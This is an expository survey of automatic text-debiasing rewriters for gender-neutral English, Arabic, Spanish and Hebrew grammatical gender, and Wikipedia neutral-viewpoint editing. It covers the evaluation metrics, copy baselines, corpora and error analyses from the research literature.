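# Debiasing text by rewriting: grammatical gender, neutral viewpoint and gender-neutral English

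## What a debiasing rewriter does and how it is scored

Debiasing by rewriting means automatically revising a text to remove one unwanted attribute, such as a needless "he" or an opinion stated as fact, while leaving the rest unchanged. A system that does this, called a rewriter, takes a text and a target attribute, which is the property the output should have, and returns a new version. The new version must have the target attribute, read well and otherwise keep the meaning of the original. Most of the difficulty comes from the last requirement, called meaning preservation.

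Most of the research concerns grammatical gender, viewpoint or gender-neutral English. In Arabic, a man who says "I am going to my office" uses *dhahib* for "going" and a woman uses *dhahiba*, so a rewriter that adapts the man's sentence for a woman changes one word. Linguists call this re-inflection. *User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor, 2022) presents an Arabic system for sentences that involve a speaker and a listener, each of whom may want masculine or feminine forms. *MORPHOGEN* (2026) tests 15 language models on turning first-person sentences into the opposite gender in French, Arabic and Hindi.

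For viewpoint, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, give the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" presupposes that McCain is unprincipled. With "described" in its place, the headline reports only that somebody holds this view. They call this neutralizing and take their standard from Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, which tells editors not to present opinions as facts.

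In an English example from *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021), "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" becomes "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up".

"Debiasing" also refers to work that tries to repair the model that produces the text. For instance, researchers have removed directions associated with prejudice from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. A rewriter instead edits the text, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so it can be used on systems that only their owners can retrain. Alhafni and colleagues, for example, ran theirs on the Arabic output of Google Translate. The drawback is that each text has to be corrected separately.

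### Rules, training and sentence pairs

The simplest rewriter is a list of substitutions, such as "she" to "they" and "fireman" to "firefighter". Some words have more than one replacement, though. "Her" becomes "their" in "This is her pen" but "them" in "This pen belongs to her". Verbs must also agree with their new subjects, so "he grows" becomes "they grow", but "is" stays the same when its subject is a noun such as "dream". Hand-written rules therefore need a parser, a program that identifies the subject of each verb. Arabic is harder still, because a single written word can carry one gender in its stem and another in a pronoun attached to its end.

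The alternative is to train a model on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentence pairs, each an original and its rewritten version. The model has usually been an encoder-decoder, a neural network in which one half turns the input sentence into vectors of numbers and the other half produces the output from them word by word. Engineers developed this design for machine translation, and a rewriter of this type in effect translates English into English. Ready-made pairs are scarce. Pryzant and colleagues collected about 180,000 from Wikipedia revisions that editors had justified on grounds of neutrality. Sun and colleagues found few natural pairs for gender-neutral English, so they used a set of rules to generate them.

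Rewriters also use language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text and can therefore assign a probability to any sentence. Early systems produced a sentence once with "their" and once with "them", then used a language model to pick the more probable version. Today's general-purpose language models do the whole rewrite from an instruction in plain English, so they can work without a parallel corpus. Testers still need a parallel corpus, because most standard measures compare the output with a reference, a version that a person wrote or approved.

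### Measures that compare words

Word error rate, which comes from speech recognition, counts the changes that separate an output from its reference. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the length of the reference. If a system returns the fireman sentence unchanged, four words ("His", "fireman", "he" and "grows") differ from the eleven-word reference, and none are missing or added. The word error rate is therefore 4/11, or 36%.

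By contrast, higher is better for BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, and 100 is a perfect match. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) describe the calculation in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. It starts with the proportion of the output's words that occur in the reference, counting a repeated word only as often as the reference contains it, and then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four proportions, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. For the untouched fireman sentence, the proportions are 7/11, 4/10, 3/9 and 2/8, which gives a BLEU of 38.

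Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference. It is easy to understand but very strict, since most sentences have several good rewrites. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 of their models' errors. In 42% of them, the model had made a different change from the Wikipedia editor's, and four in five of those changes still neutralized the sentence.

The measure best suited to rewriting looks only at the edits. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that also appear in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. A single score combines them:

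F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, adopted this version for a competition between grammar checkers. In their example, the system corrects one of three errors and changes nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F0.5 is 5/7, or about 0.71. F0.5 weights precision twice as heavily as recall, on the reasoning that users forgive a missed error more readily than a wrong correction. Alhafni and colleagues used the same score for rewriting grammatical gender in Arabic.

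It is useful when two outputs for the fireman sentence each get one word wrong. Suppose one rewriter misses the verb, and another makes all four changes but also replaces "dream" with "ambition". The second rewriter is over-editing, which means changing words that did not need to change.

| Output | Word error rate | BLEU | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 36% | 38 | no edits | 0 | 0 |
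| "... when they grows up" | 9% | 81 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| "Their ambition is to be ..." | 9% | 81 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.83 |
| The reference itself | 0% | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Word error rate and BLEU give the missed verb and the needless synonym the same score. F0.5 scores the missed verb higher, but that order may be wrong, since "they grows" is ungrammatical and "ambition" does little harm. The case for favoring precision also came from grammar checking. In gender rewriting, omissions are less clearly the lesser fault, because a missed word can leave a woman addressed as a man.

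### Why an unchanged sentence scores about 90

A copy baseline is the score a system gets by returning its input unchanged. This score is poor on the fireman sentence, which is unusually dense in gendered words, but it was about 90 BLEU on three early test sets, one for each kind of attribute.

| Test | BLEU of the copy | The copy on another measure | Best BLEU in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
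| Gender-neutral English (Sun and colleagues) | 90.32 | word error rate 12.40% | 99.63 |
| Wikipedia neutrality (Pryzant and colleagues) | 91.33 | exact match 0% | 93.94 |
| Arabic gender, development set (Alhafni and colleagues) | 89.36 | recall 0, F0.5 0 | 98.05 |

The reason is that the right answer is mostly the input. The Wikipedia test contains only sentences in which the editor changed or deleted a single word, and those sentences average about 26 words. In the Arabic corpus 46% of the sentences have no gendered word at all, so for nearly half of them copying is correct. (The two English figures sit oddly together. If copying leaves 12.40% of the words wrong, about 88% match, and BLEU normally comes out below the share of matching words. Probably the paper averaged or split the text differently for the two measures.)

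Because an unchanged copy already scores about 90 BLEU, the metric leaves little room to tell good systems from bad, and it can rank them backwards. Pryzant and colleagues tested four existing systems from machine translation and style transfer (rewriting text from one style into another, such as informal to formal). All four scored between 84.95 and 89.03, below the copy. Yet human raters judged that all four reduced bias, and two of them reproduced the editor's exact sentence about 24% of the time, which the copy can never do. Across their systems, BLEU correlated fairly well with the raters' judgments of fluency (0.65), less with bias (0.34) and hardly at all with meaning (0.16).

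The problem is worse when testers have no reference and compute BLEU between output and input instead. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) points out that a copy of the input then gets the maximum score while failing at the task. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) observes that a model can score 100% on a test that checks only the attribute by producing only words typical of the target style.

### Scoring attribute and meaning separately

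Style transfer researchers have settled on scoring attribute, content and fluency separately. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) lists the usual automatic proxies: a trained classifier for attribute, BLEU or the similarity between sentence vectors for content, and a language model's perplexity for fluency. Perplexity measures roughly how improbable a sentence is under the model. The content score is the weakest of the three, because any similarity score between input and output falls when the rewriter makes the requested change.

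How well the common measures match human ratings depends on the outputs being scored. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) first tested these measures on ordinary system outputs, where BLEU did fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.57. They then built 500 harder cases. Each source sentence had one rewrite that changed the style a great deal but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained a factual error. For example, one source sentence says that the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian president, and the close rewrite replaces the Brazilian president with "the Brazilian first lady".

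On these cases the correlation for BLEU was −0.17, so worse rewrites tended to score slightly higher. Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, reached 0.82 when asked to rate how well the content had survived the requested change. The test set was designed to make similarity scores fail, and none of its six tasks involves gender or encyclopedic neutrality, so −0.17 doesn't estimate how well BLEU works on an ordinary gender test. The result does show that a rewrite can change a fact and still get a high similarity score.

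Newer work tries several ways around the problem. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) has a model replace the pronouns in a biography, then multiplies the share of "he" and "she" that disappeared by the share of the other content words that stayed. A model therefore loses points for cutting the text short. If every word except the pronouns counts as content, a model that stops the fireman sentence after "fireman" scores 6/9, or 0.67. But the correct rewrite scores only 0.78, because it also replaces two of those nine words, "fireman" and "grows".

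The organizers of the 2026 competition in gender-inclusive rewriting at LT-EDI, a workshop on language technology and inclusion, used a language model as judge, with human experts checking samples. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, who came third of nine in English, describe the scheme in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (2026). The judge grades the removal of gender assumptions, the neutrality of the wording, and quality, which covers both fluency and meaning. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three grades. An output with full marks on the two gender grades and 40% for quality would therefore score 80%, the same as Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's entry, which got 80% on each of the three. Their identical grades also make it unclear how well the judge distinguished the three criteria.

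Human ratings remain the standard measure, but two papers can both report that meaning was preserved after asking raters quite different questions. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), annotators answered yes or no to whether the core meaning survived. One example of a "yes" in the guidelines is a sentence about a seminar that inspired a woman and gave her the confidence to move forward, rewritten as "She felt motivated after the woman-to-woman seminar". The rewrite drops the confidence and adds "woman-to-woman". Pryzant and colleagues had raters score the difference in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different), which would register a change of that size.

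### Why more change puts meaning at risk

When the attribute is part of the grammar, a rewriter can change it with almost no other loss of meaning. The four replacements in the fireman sentence remove the boy's gender, as intended, and keep the ambition. Viewpoint is harder to change because a word that expresses an attitude often makes a claim as well. In one of the Wikipedia pairs, "the deepest game in the world", about Go, becomes "one of the deepest games", which is a weaker claim. In another sentence, an editor replaced a man's "exploitation" of leased labor with his "use" of it, which removed an accusation that may have been true. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a better system would check whether a presupposition is correct before treating it as bias.

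On a bias scale from −2 to 2, where lower means less biased relative to the original, raters gave the editors' own versions an average of −0.55 and the paper's two proposed systems −0.47 and −0.42. Their average ratings for difference in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 1.13, 1.00 and 0.76, in the same order. The more bias a version removed, the more raters thought its meaning had changed.

Not every attribute shows this conflict between changing style and keeping content. Pauli and colleagues compared human ratings of style change and content preservation across existing datasets. For turning negative reviews into positive ones, the correlation was −0.34, so rewrites that changed the style more tended to keep less content. For simplifying text, it was 0.71 on one dataset, apparently because the better systems were better at everything. The conflict is strongest when the same words carry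 both the attribute and the message, and researchers measured it early in systems that change how a person is portrayed.

Each unnecessary replacement is another chance to alter a fact, and it brings the text no nearer to the target. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan saw an extreme form of over-editing in the competition's second task, which asked for replies to biased statements. They pushed a small language model toward inclusive wording by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. "Girls are bad at science" became "People of all gender identities can excel in STEM fields", which contradicts the original and broadens its subject beyond science. Some departure was expected in a reply, but they also judged the results as minimal edits and found that 25 of 47 changed far more than necessary. "Boys are careless" became a statement that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility",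 which is gender-neutral but extends the insult to everyone.

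## Changing grammatical gender in Spanish, Hebrew and Arabic, 2019 to 2022

In English, a program can often change a person's gender by replacing "he" with "she", because few other words depend on the pronoun. In Spanish, articles and adjectives must match the noun's gender, which grammarians call agreement. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means that the German engineer, a man, is very skilled. For a woman it becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". The article, the noun and both adjectives change, while *es* ("is") and *muy* ("very") stay the same. A program that replaces only the noun produces the ungrammatical phrase "el ingeniera alemán".

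Languages also mark gender on different words. Hebrew verbs change with the gender of their subject, but Spanish verbs don't. In Arabic, men and women say "I wrote" the same way but "I am happy" differently. A rewriter for these languages therefore has to work out which words in each sentence must change together.

### Spanish and Hebrew: finding the words that agree

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wanted to balance training data. Text mentions male engineers more often than female ones, and a language model trained on it learns to associate the job with men. One remedy is to add a copy of each such sentence with the gender reversed. In English, swapping pairs of words does this well enough. For languages with agreement they proposed four steps:

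1. Analyze the sentence, recording each word's dictionary form, part of speech, gender and number, and the word on which it depends grammatically.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other words must change with it.
4. Produce the new written forms, so that *experto* marked as feminine plural becomes *expertas*.

The third step was the new one. Their model gives a probability to every possible set of tags for the sentence, where a tag records a word's gender and number:

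Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the list of tags, T the tree of grammatical links between the words, and p their parts of speech. The product runs over the links. For each word i and the word j it depends on, ψ measures how well their tags fit together, given the parts of speech and the type of link ℓ. An adjective and its noun get a high score if both are feminine and a low one if their genders differ.

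The other factor, φ, discourages changes to the rest of the sentence. It equals α, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set the logarithm of α to 1, which makes α about 2.7. So once the engineer has been changed to a woman, *alemán* becomes *alemana* only if ψ is more than 2.7 times as high for the matching pair as for the mismatched one.

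This design needs no parallel corpus, because any correct sentence shows which words agree. The model learned ψ from ordinary sentences annotated with their grammar, about 14,000 in Spanish and 5,000 in Hebrew.

To test the model, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. In Spanish, 93% of the words whose gender the model changed were ones that should have changed (precision), and it found 74% of all such words (recall). In Hebrew, precision was 87% and recall was 62%. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 82 for Spanish and 73 for Hebrew. Simple hand-written agreement rules were slightly more precise but found only 51% of the words in Spanish and 40% in Hebrew.

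The paper also reports that 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew words came out in the correct written form. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that only about a fifth of the words counted had to change, so leaving every word unchanged would already get about 80% right.

The model missed some words because of a limit in its design. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change *ingeniero* and leave *escritor* masculine. Two nouns joined by "and" can refer to people of different genders, and the tree doesn't show that these two refer to the same man. Adding that information would create loops among the links, and the exact calculation that Zmigrod and colleagues used works only without loops.

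They then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language, with and without the added copies. They measured stereotyping as the gap in log-probability between phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" ("The good engineer", male) and "La ingeniera buena" (female). The added sentences reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. They report no loss of grammaticality on average, though Hebrew was an exception.

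The engineer example also shows the harm that simple swapping does. In the original Spanish model the gap was 3.7, and with the new method it fell to 2.0. With naive swapping it was still 3.9, and the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" had become more probable than either correct phrase. (The paper's table gives 6.2 for the swapped model, which doesn't match the phrase scores printed above it.)

Training data can tolerate some bad sentences, but leaving a quarter of the gendered words unchanged would be much harder to accept in a message to a particular woman. Researchers working on Arabic had such messages in mind.

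### Arabic: identify first, then re-inflect

The English sentence "I am a doctor" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but an Arabic speaker has to choose between *tabib* (a man) and *tabiba* (a woman). Translation programs often made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Habash, Bouamor and Chung (2019) argued in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic* that better training data could not fully solve this, because even a perfectly balanced system will be wrong for some users if it returns a single translation. They proposed leaving the translation system alone and rewriting its output in both genders, so that the user, or a program with access to the user's profile, could choose.

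That required a parallel corpus, and they built the first one for Arabic. They took 12,000 film and television subtitles in the first person singular. Four native speakers marked each sentence as masculine, feminine or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the opposite gender by replacing words one for one. About 91% of the sentences did not show the speaker's gender, because Arabic first-person verbs are the same for men and women. Gender appears mostly in sentences such as "I am happy" or "I am a Muslim". Among the gendered sentences, masculine ones were almost twice as common, so the researchers balanced the two by adding the rewritten versions as inputs.

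They then compared two designs. In the first, a classifier labeled each sentence masculine, feminine or neither, and a separate model rewrote it only if it had the wrong gender. In the second, a single model rewrote every sentence without classifying it first. All the rewriting models worked letter by letter, because Arabic marks gender largely in word endings and such models can handle words that weren't in their training data.

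On clean Arabic, the two-step system, which identifies gender first, clearly outperformed the single model. It scored a BLEU of 98.22 for masculine targets and 98.31 for feminine ones, compared with 97.05 for copying the input unchanged. The single model scored 96.12 and 95.93, lower than copying, because it introduced mistakes into sentences that were already correct.

The order reversed on Google Translate's Arabic output, where the single model raised BLEU for feminine targets from 11.18 to 12.08 and the two-step system raised it only to 11.42. Habash and colleagues suspected that their classifier, trained on clean subtitles, performed poorly on text with errors typical of machine translation. It also labelled ten sentences masculine for every feminine one in Google's output, compared with two to one in the original subtitles.

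### One model for both genders

Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2020), in *Gender-Aware Reinflection using Linguistically Enhanced Neural Models*, returned to a single model. The 2019 system had separate rewriters for masculine and feminine output, while the new model learned both from the same data and received the desired gender as an additional input. With each letter, it also received a dictionary's information on whether the word was masculine or feminine.

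Both changes helped. On the development set, the joint model reached an F0.5 of 71.2, compared with 60.0 for two separate models of the same design and 65.6 for the joint model without the dictionary information. On the test set, the full joint model scored 74.4, against 70.8 for the 2019 system. A table of word replacements counted from the training data scored 64.9, which suggests that much of the task is looking up known pairs.

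The model's remaining errors on the development set, all checked by hand, were 128 wrong words in 106 sentences. In 87 cases, or 68%, the model had failed to change a gendered word, as in "I'm an artist, sir", where it left the masculine *fannan* although the target was a woman. Another 31 were wrong changes, including a few strings of repeated letters such as "qqq" for "worried". In the last 10, the model was right and the reference was wrong.

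Missed changes were more common when the target was feminine (52) than when it was masculine (35). Alhafni and colleagues gave the plausible reason that the feminine form in Arabic usually has a visible ending, while the masculine is the plain word. A model can therefore detect a feminine word that must become masculine more easily than a masculine word that must become feminine.

### Adding a listener

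Both systems dealt only with "I". Many sentences also address someone, and "I am a doctor and you are a nurse" has four correct Arabic translations. Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2021) extended the collection to cover the listener in *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0*. They chose 52,000 more subtitles whose English versions contained a form of "I" or "you", had professional linguists annotate them, and had the older sentences annotated again for "you".

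Removing faulty subtitles left 58,035 sentences. The linguists wrote one counterpart for each sentence that marked the gender of only the speaker or only the listener, and three for each sentence that marked both. With these counterparts, the balanced corpus has 80,326 sentences and about 597,000 words, 9.7% of which are gendered.

The linguists could replace words but not add or remove any, so every version of a sentence has the same number of words in the same order. This let a program label each word by comparing the versions. A word that differs only when the speaker's gender changes must refer to the speaker. The guidelines also ruled out guessing gender, so the linguists left names unchanged, however masculine or feminine they sounded, and treated the speaker's gender as unspecified in "you are my husband".

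In 96.9% of the replacements, the new word was another form of the old one. The rest needed a different word, such as "sister" for "brother", and these replacements can change more than grammar. For a female listener, "Dad, I am here" becomes "Mom, I am here", which is correct if the user is now writing to their mother. If somebody picks the wrong setting, the sentence is still fluent but addresses the wrong parent.

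### The 2022 system step by step

The system that Alhafni and colleagues trained on this corpus again identified gender before changing anything, but now did so for each word separately. For example, a user might want to change "Sa'ida haqqan bi-ma'rifatikunna ya sayyidat" ("Really glad to know you, ladies"), spoken by a woman, into the version in which a man addresses men.

The system first labels every word with CAMeLBERT, an Arabic language model trained to fill in hidden words and then trained further for this task. Each word gets two labels, one for the word itself and one for any pronoun attached to its end. Each label can be masculine speaker, feminine speaker, masculine listener, feminine listener or none, which makes 25 combinations. *Sa'ida* ("glad") gets "feminine speaker". In *bi-ma'rifatikunna* ("to know you"), only the ending *-kunna* is gendered, and it gets "feminine listener",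 as does *sayyidat* ("ladies"). The other two words get no gender.

The system compares the labels with the requested genders and changes only the words that conflict, so it can't over-edit the rest. Here, three words conflict. If the user had asked for a man addressing women, only *sa'ida* would change.

To generate alternatives for each conflicting word, the system tries up to three methods in a fixed order, moving to the next only if the previous one doesn't cover the word.

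The first method is a lookup in the training corpus. The system uses counts to estimate P(y | w, v, g), the probability that word w, coming after word v, turns into y when the desired gender is g. If the corpus has no example of those two words together, the system uses counts for the single word. The second method is a morphological generator, which uses a dictionary and rules for Arabic word forms to take the word apart and build its counterpart. It needs no training examples. For words that neither method can handle, a small neural network spells out a new form letter by letter and outputs its three best attempts.

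**Choosing in context.** These methods hardly consider the sentence, and they often return several candidates, because written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels and one spelling can stand for several words. The system therefore builds every candidate sentence and ranks them with CAMeLBERT:

score(s) = Σ log P(sᵢ | s without sᵢ)

It hides each piece of the sentence in turn, estimates that piece's probability from the rest, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sentence with the highest total is chosen. For the example this should give "Sa'id haqqan bi-ma'rifatikum ya sada", or "Really glad to know you, gentlemen".

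The development results show how much each method of generating words contributes. All rows except the first use the same labeling and ranking steps.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model that rewrites the whole sentence | 78.97 | 79.84 | 79.14 |
| Corpus lookup only | 88.22 | 71.22 | 84.20 |
| Morphological generator only | 84.48 | 75.29 | 82.47 |
| Neural network only | 84.62 | 73.32 | 82.09 |
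| Lookup, then generator | 88.59 | 85.84 | 88.02 |
| Lookup, then generator, then neural network | 88.46 | 86.74 | 88.11 |

The lookup and the generator each handle cases the other misses, and together they account for nearly all of the system's performance. The neural network adds 0.09 points. The researchers also ran another 800,000 subtitles through their system and added the output to the training data. That raised F0.5 on the test set from 88.17 to 88.42, their best result.

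All three Arabic systems share the older first-person test set. Between 2019 and 2022, recall on that set rose from 52.0 to 73.2 while precision barely moved, from 77.7 to 78.6, so nearly all the progress came from finding more of the words that had to change.

### Where the errors came from

The best system produced four versions of each development sentence, one for each combination of speaker and listener gender. Errors appeared in 1,475 of these 26,588 outputs (5.5%), and Alhafni and colleagues traced each faulty output to one of the system's three steps.

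| Speaker and listener | Labeling | Generating | Choosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to man | 150 | 69 | 49 | 268 |
| Woman to man | 194 | 50 | 35 | 279 |
| Man to woman | 325 | 82 | 73 | 480 |
| Woman to woman | 324 | 66 | 58 | 448 |

The labeling step caused 67.3% of the errors, although it labeled 98.9% of words correctly. That accuracy is high partly because about nine in ten words in the corpus have no gender.

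The paper reports that errors increase with every feminine target, but its counts show a clear increase only when the listener is a woman. Outputs addressed to a woman had 928 errors and those addressed to a man had 547, while the speaker's gender made almost no difference (727 errors for women and 748 for men). The corpus contains about five times as many words marked for the listener as for the speaker, which gives the system more chances to miss a masculine word that should become feminine. That would fit the 2020 explanation that plain masculine forms are harder to recognize, but the paper doesn't test it.

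The most practical result concerns Google Translate, which by then offered both genders for some languages but not for Arabic. Alhafni and colleagues translated the English side of their test set with it and ran the Arabic output through their rewriter. They compared each version with the matching reference:

| Speaker and listener | BLEU of Google Translate | BLEU after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
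| Man to man | 13.59 | 13.71 |
| Woman to man | 13.15 | 13.64 |
| Man to woman | 11.38 | 13.30 |
| Woman to woman | 10.96 | 13.23 |

Google's translations matched the all-male references best and the all-female ones worst. Rewriting closed most of that gap, raising the score by 2.27 points for two women and 0.12 for two men. The scores are low partly because the test has only one reference, a subtitle, for each translation. They are good evidence that the rewriter moved the gender in the right direction, but only a reader of Arabic could judge how many correct sentences it damaged.

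### The shared task and the public tool

In 2022 the same group organized a competition on the problem, described in *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022). The new test set began with 5,000 subtitles and grew to 7,318 sentences after they balanced the genders. Fifteen teams registered and five took part, but none beat the existing system. There was room to improve on it, since two human annotators working independently on 500 of the sentences produced identical rewrites 96.2% of the time.

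| Entry | F0.5 | F0.5 without punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo Team | 75.42 | 83.76 |
| Qaddoumi | 59.68 | 63.35 |
| UDEL-NLP | 59.08 | 70.22 |
| CasaNLP | 55.45 | 87.04 |
| Distinguishers | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Existing 2022 system | 87.78 | 87.65 |

The organizers added the second column because they noticed that many of the errors had nothing to do with gender. Most teams used models that write out the whole sentence again, and some of these models changed the punctuation. The scorer counted each of these changes as a wrong edit. With punctuation removed, CasaNLP went from fourth place to first and came within a point of the existing system.

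CasaNLP borrowed that system's publicly available labeling step to mark the words that had to change, then passed the marked sentence to AraT5, a general Arabic encoder-decoder model. The Cairo Team trained its own labelers and copied from the rewritten sentence only the words those labelers had flagged. Qaddoumi and UDEL-NLP skipped labeling and did worse than CasaNLP and the Cairo Team when punctuation was not counted. Qaddoumi spelled the Arabic in Latin letters and trained an English grammar checker on the result. The Distinguishers used the same labeler as CasaNLP but came last of the five, with a rewriting model that processed one word at a time.

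The group also put its rewriter on a public website, which Alhafni, Obeid and Habash (2022) describe in *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter*. The site has a text box with two gender buttons for the speaker and two for the listener. A user can select one gender, both or neither for each person and gets up to four versions of the text, with the gendered words in color. The site first translates English input with Google Translate. The researchers suggest that other websites could build in the same controls, and give as examples an Arabic recipe site that addresses its readers as women and a career-advice article from the Arabic edition of *Harvard Business Review* that addresses them as men.

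The tool changes only words that refer to "I" or "you". Words that refer to anyone else, such as a colleague, keep the gender the text or the translator gave them. Alhafni and colleagues listed support for third persons as future work.

### Language models since 2023

All of these systems predate the general-purpose chat models, and newer models have rarely been tested on the same task. In *Dolphin*, Nagoudi, El-Shangiti and colleagues (2023) included the Arabic gender corpus in a benchmark of 50 test sets for Arabic text generation, then trained and compared five Arabic and multilingual models on it. Their version of the task is simpler because models only have to rewrite a sentence in the opposite gender. *GPTAraEval* (2023), an evaluation of ChatGPT on Arabic, includes rewriting text in a specific style, a broad category that need not involve gender.

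The 2026 MORPHOGEN test covers Arabic, but only in the first person, so it leaves out the harder case of a speaker and a listener with independent genders. Results for 2025 or 2026 models on the two-person corpus are hard to find, and the 2022 scores don't show how such models would do. They might well make fewer gender errors than the 2022 system, but they might also lose points for tidying punctuation or spelling, as the competition entries did.

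### Only two genders

All the Arabic rewriters offer only a masculine and a feminine version, so they don't help people who want neither. People can also use the software to misgender others on purpose, and the organizers of the shared task warn that such systems could be used to discriminate against certain identities or erase them.

The researchers raise the first objection themselves in their papers from 2020 on, and reply that they know of no published sociolinguistic research on non-binary or genderless expression in Arabic. In 2020 Alhafni and colleagues pointed to grassroots efforts such as the Ebdal Project, which works on queer language and translation. Later papers add that Arabic systems should adopt new forms as people begin to use them.

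This is a reasonable answer for new forms, because annotators can hardly write thousands of reference sentences in forms that speakers have not settled on. It is weaker for wording that avoids gender, because Arabic already has such wording. In 2019, Habash and colleagues found that 48 of the 50 gendered first-person sentences they examined were variations on "I am" followed by a noun or adjective. First-person verbs show no gender, so a man could often replace *ana dhahib* ("I am going") with *adhhab* ("I go"), which a woman could also say. The masculine and feminine forms of some second-person verbs differ only in a short vowel that writers normally leave out, so "you wrote" is usually spelled the same whether it addresses a man or a woman.

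A rewriter could learn to prefer such wording where it exists, but not from this corpus, because its annotators were told to produce the opposite gender and never to remove gender. In their 2022 paper, Alhafni and colleagues recommend that a system that doesn't know its user's gender should give either every gendered version or a neutral one. Their rewriter can give every gendered version but can't produce a neutral one.

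## Neutral-viewpoint rewriting trained on Wikipedia edits, 2013 to 2023

Linguists wrote the sentence pairs for the Arabic research, but pairs for neutral viewpoint already existed on Wikipedia. The site keeps every earlier version of every article, and editors can leave a short comment explaining each change. When an editor rewords a sentence and gives neutrality as the reason, the old and new versions form a pair.

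The NPOV policy requires articles to represent all significant published views fairly, in proportion and with as little editorial bias as possible. *Mind Your POV* (2018) quotes a clause that makes the policy "non-negotiable", so even a consensus among editors can't override it. An editor who sees a breach can tag the article with a notice that its neutrality is disputed, or fix the wording. One such fix changed "dictated" to "overseen".

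Wikipedia's neutrality policy covers balance as well as wording. Judging whether an article gives a fringe theory too much space requires reading the whole article and its sources. The systems described below process one sentence at a time, so they can address loaded wording but not balance.

### Framing and epistemological bias

Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected 7,464 articles that were or had been in a neutrality dispute, and all 2.7 million of their revisions. They kept the 16,819 edits that changed five words or fewer and had a comment mentioning "POV" or "NPOV". They sorted a sample of 100 of these by the kind of wording the editor had changed.

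| Kind of wording | Edits out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided term | 38 | liberated | captured |
| Entailment | 25 | murdered | killed |
| Subjective intensifier | 19 | fantastic | accurate |
| Assertive verb | 11 | claimed | stated |
| Hedge | 4 | possibly higher | higher |
| Factive verb | 3 | revealed | indicated |

Framing bias is the use of one-sided terms or intensifiers that show which side the writer is on or how the writer feels. For example, depending on their sympathies, writers might say that Israeli forces "liberated" or "captured" the eastern half of Jerusalem.

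The other four kinds make up epistemological bias, which affects how much the reader believes a statement. A factive verb such as "revealed" presupposes that what follows is true. "Claimed" and hedges such as "possibly" cast doubt on what follows. "Murdered" entails "killed" but adds that the killing was unlawful and premeditated.

Epistemological bias can make a claim sound either more or less certain than it should. In an article on a conspiracy theory, an editor replaced "pointed out" with "said". In a sentence about a writer's view that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice, another editor added "points out". Recasens and colleagues conclude that a factive verb such as "point out" is neutral when reliable sources accept the statement and biased when only one side does. A list of forbidden words can't capture this rule, and a program that sees only the sentence can't apply it.

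### Finding the biased word

They divided bias correction into three steps: finding a biased phrase, identifying the word responsible and rewording it. They worked on the second step. Given a sentence in which an editor had changed one word, their program had to identify that word. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted clues and converts the total into a probability. The clues included the word itself, its part of speech, its neighbors and whether it appeared on lists of hedges, factive verbs or emotive words. Another clue was how often editors had already changed the word for neutrality in the same article.

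On 230 test sentences, the program's top choice was the word the editor had changed 34% of the time. Choosing at random was right 2% of the time, and choosing from Wikipedia's list of words to avoid was right 10% of the time. The changed word was among the program's top three choices 59% of the time.

Recasens and colleagues gave the same sentences to untrained people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Ten people judged each sentence, and the word most of them chose matched the editor's 37% of the time. The crowd beat the program by seven sentences out of 230. Individuals were right 30% of the time.

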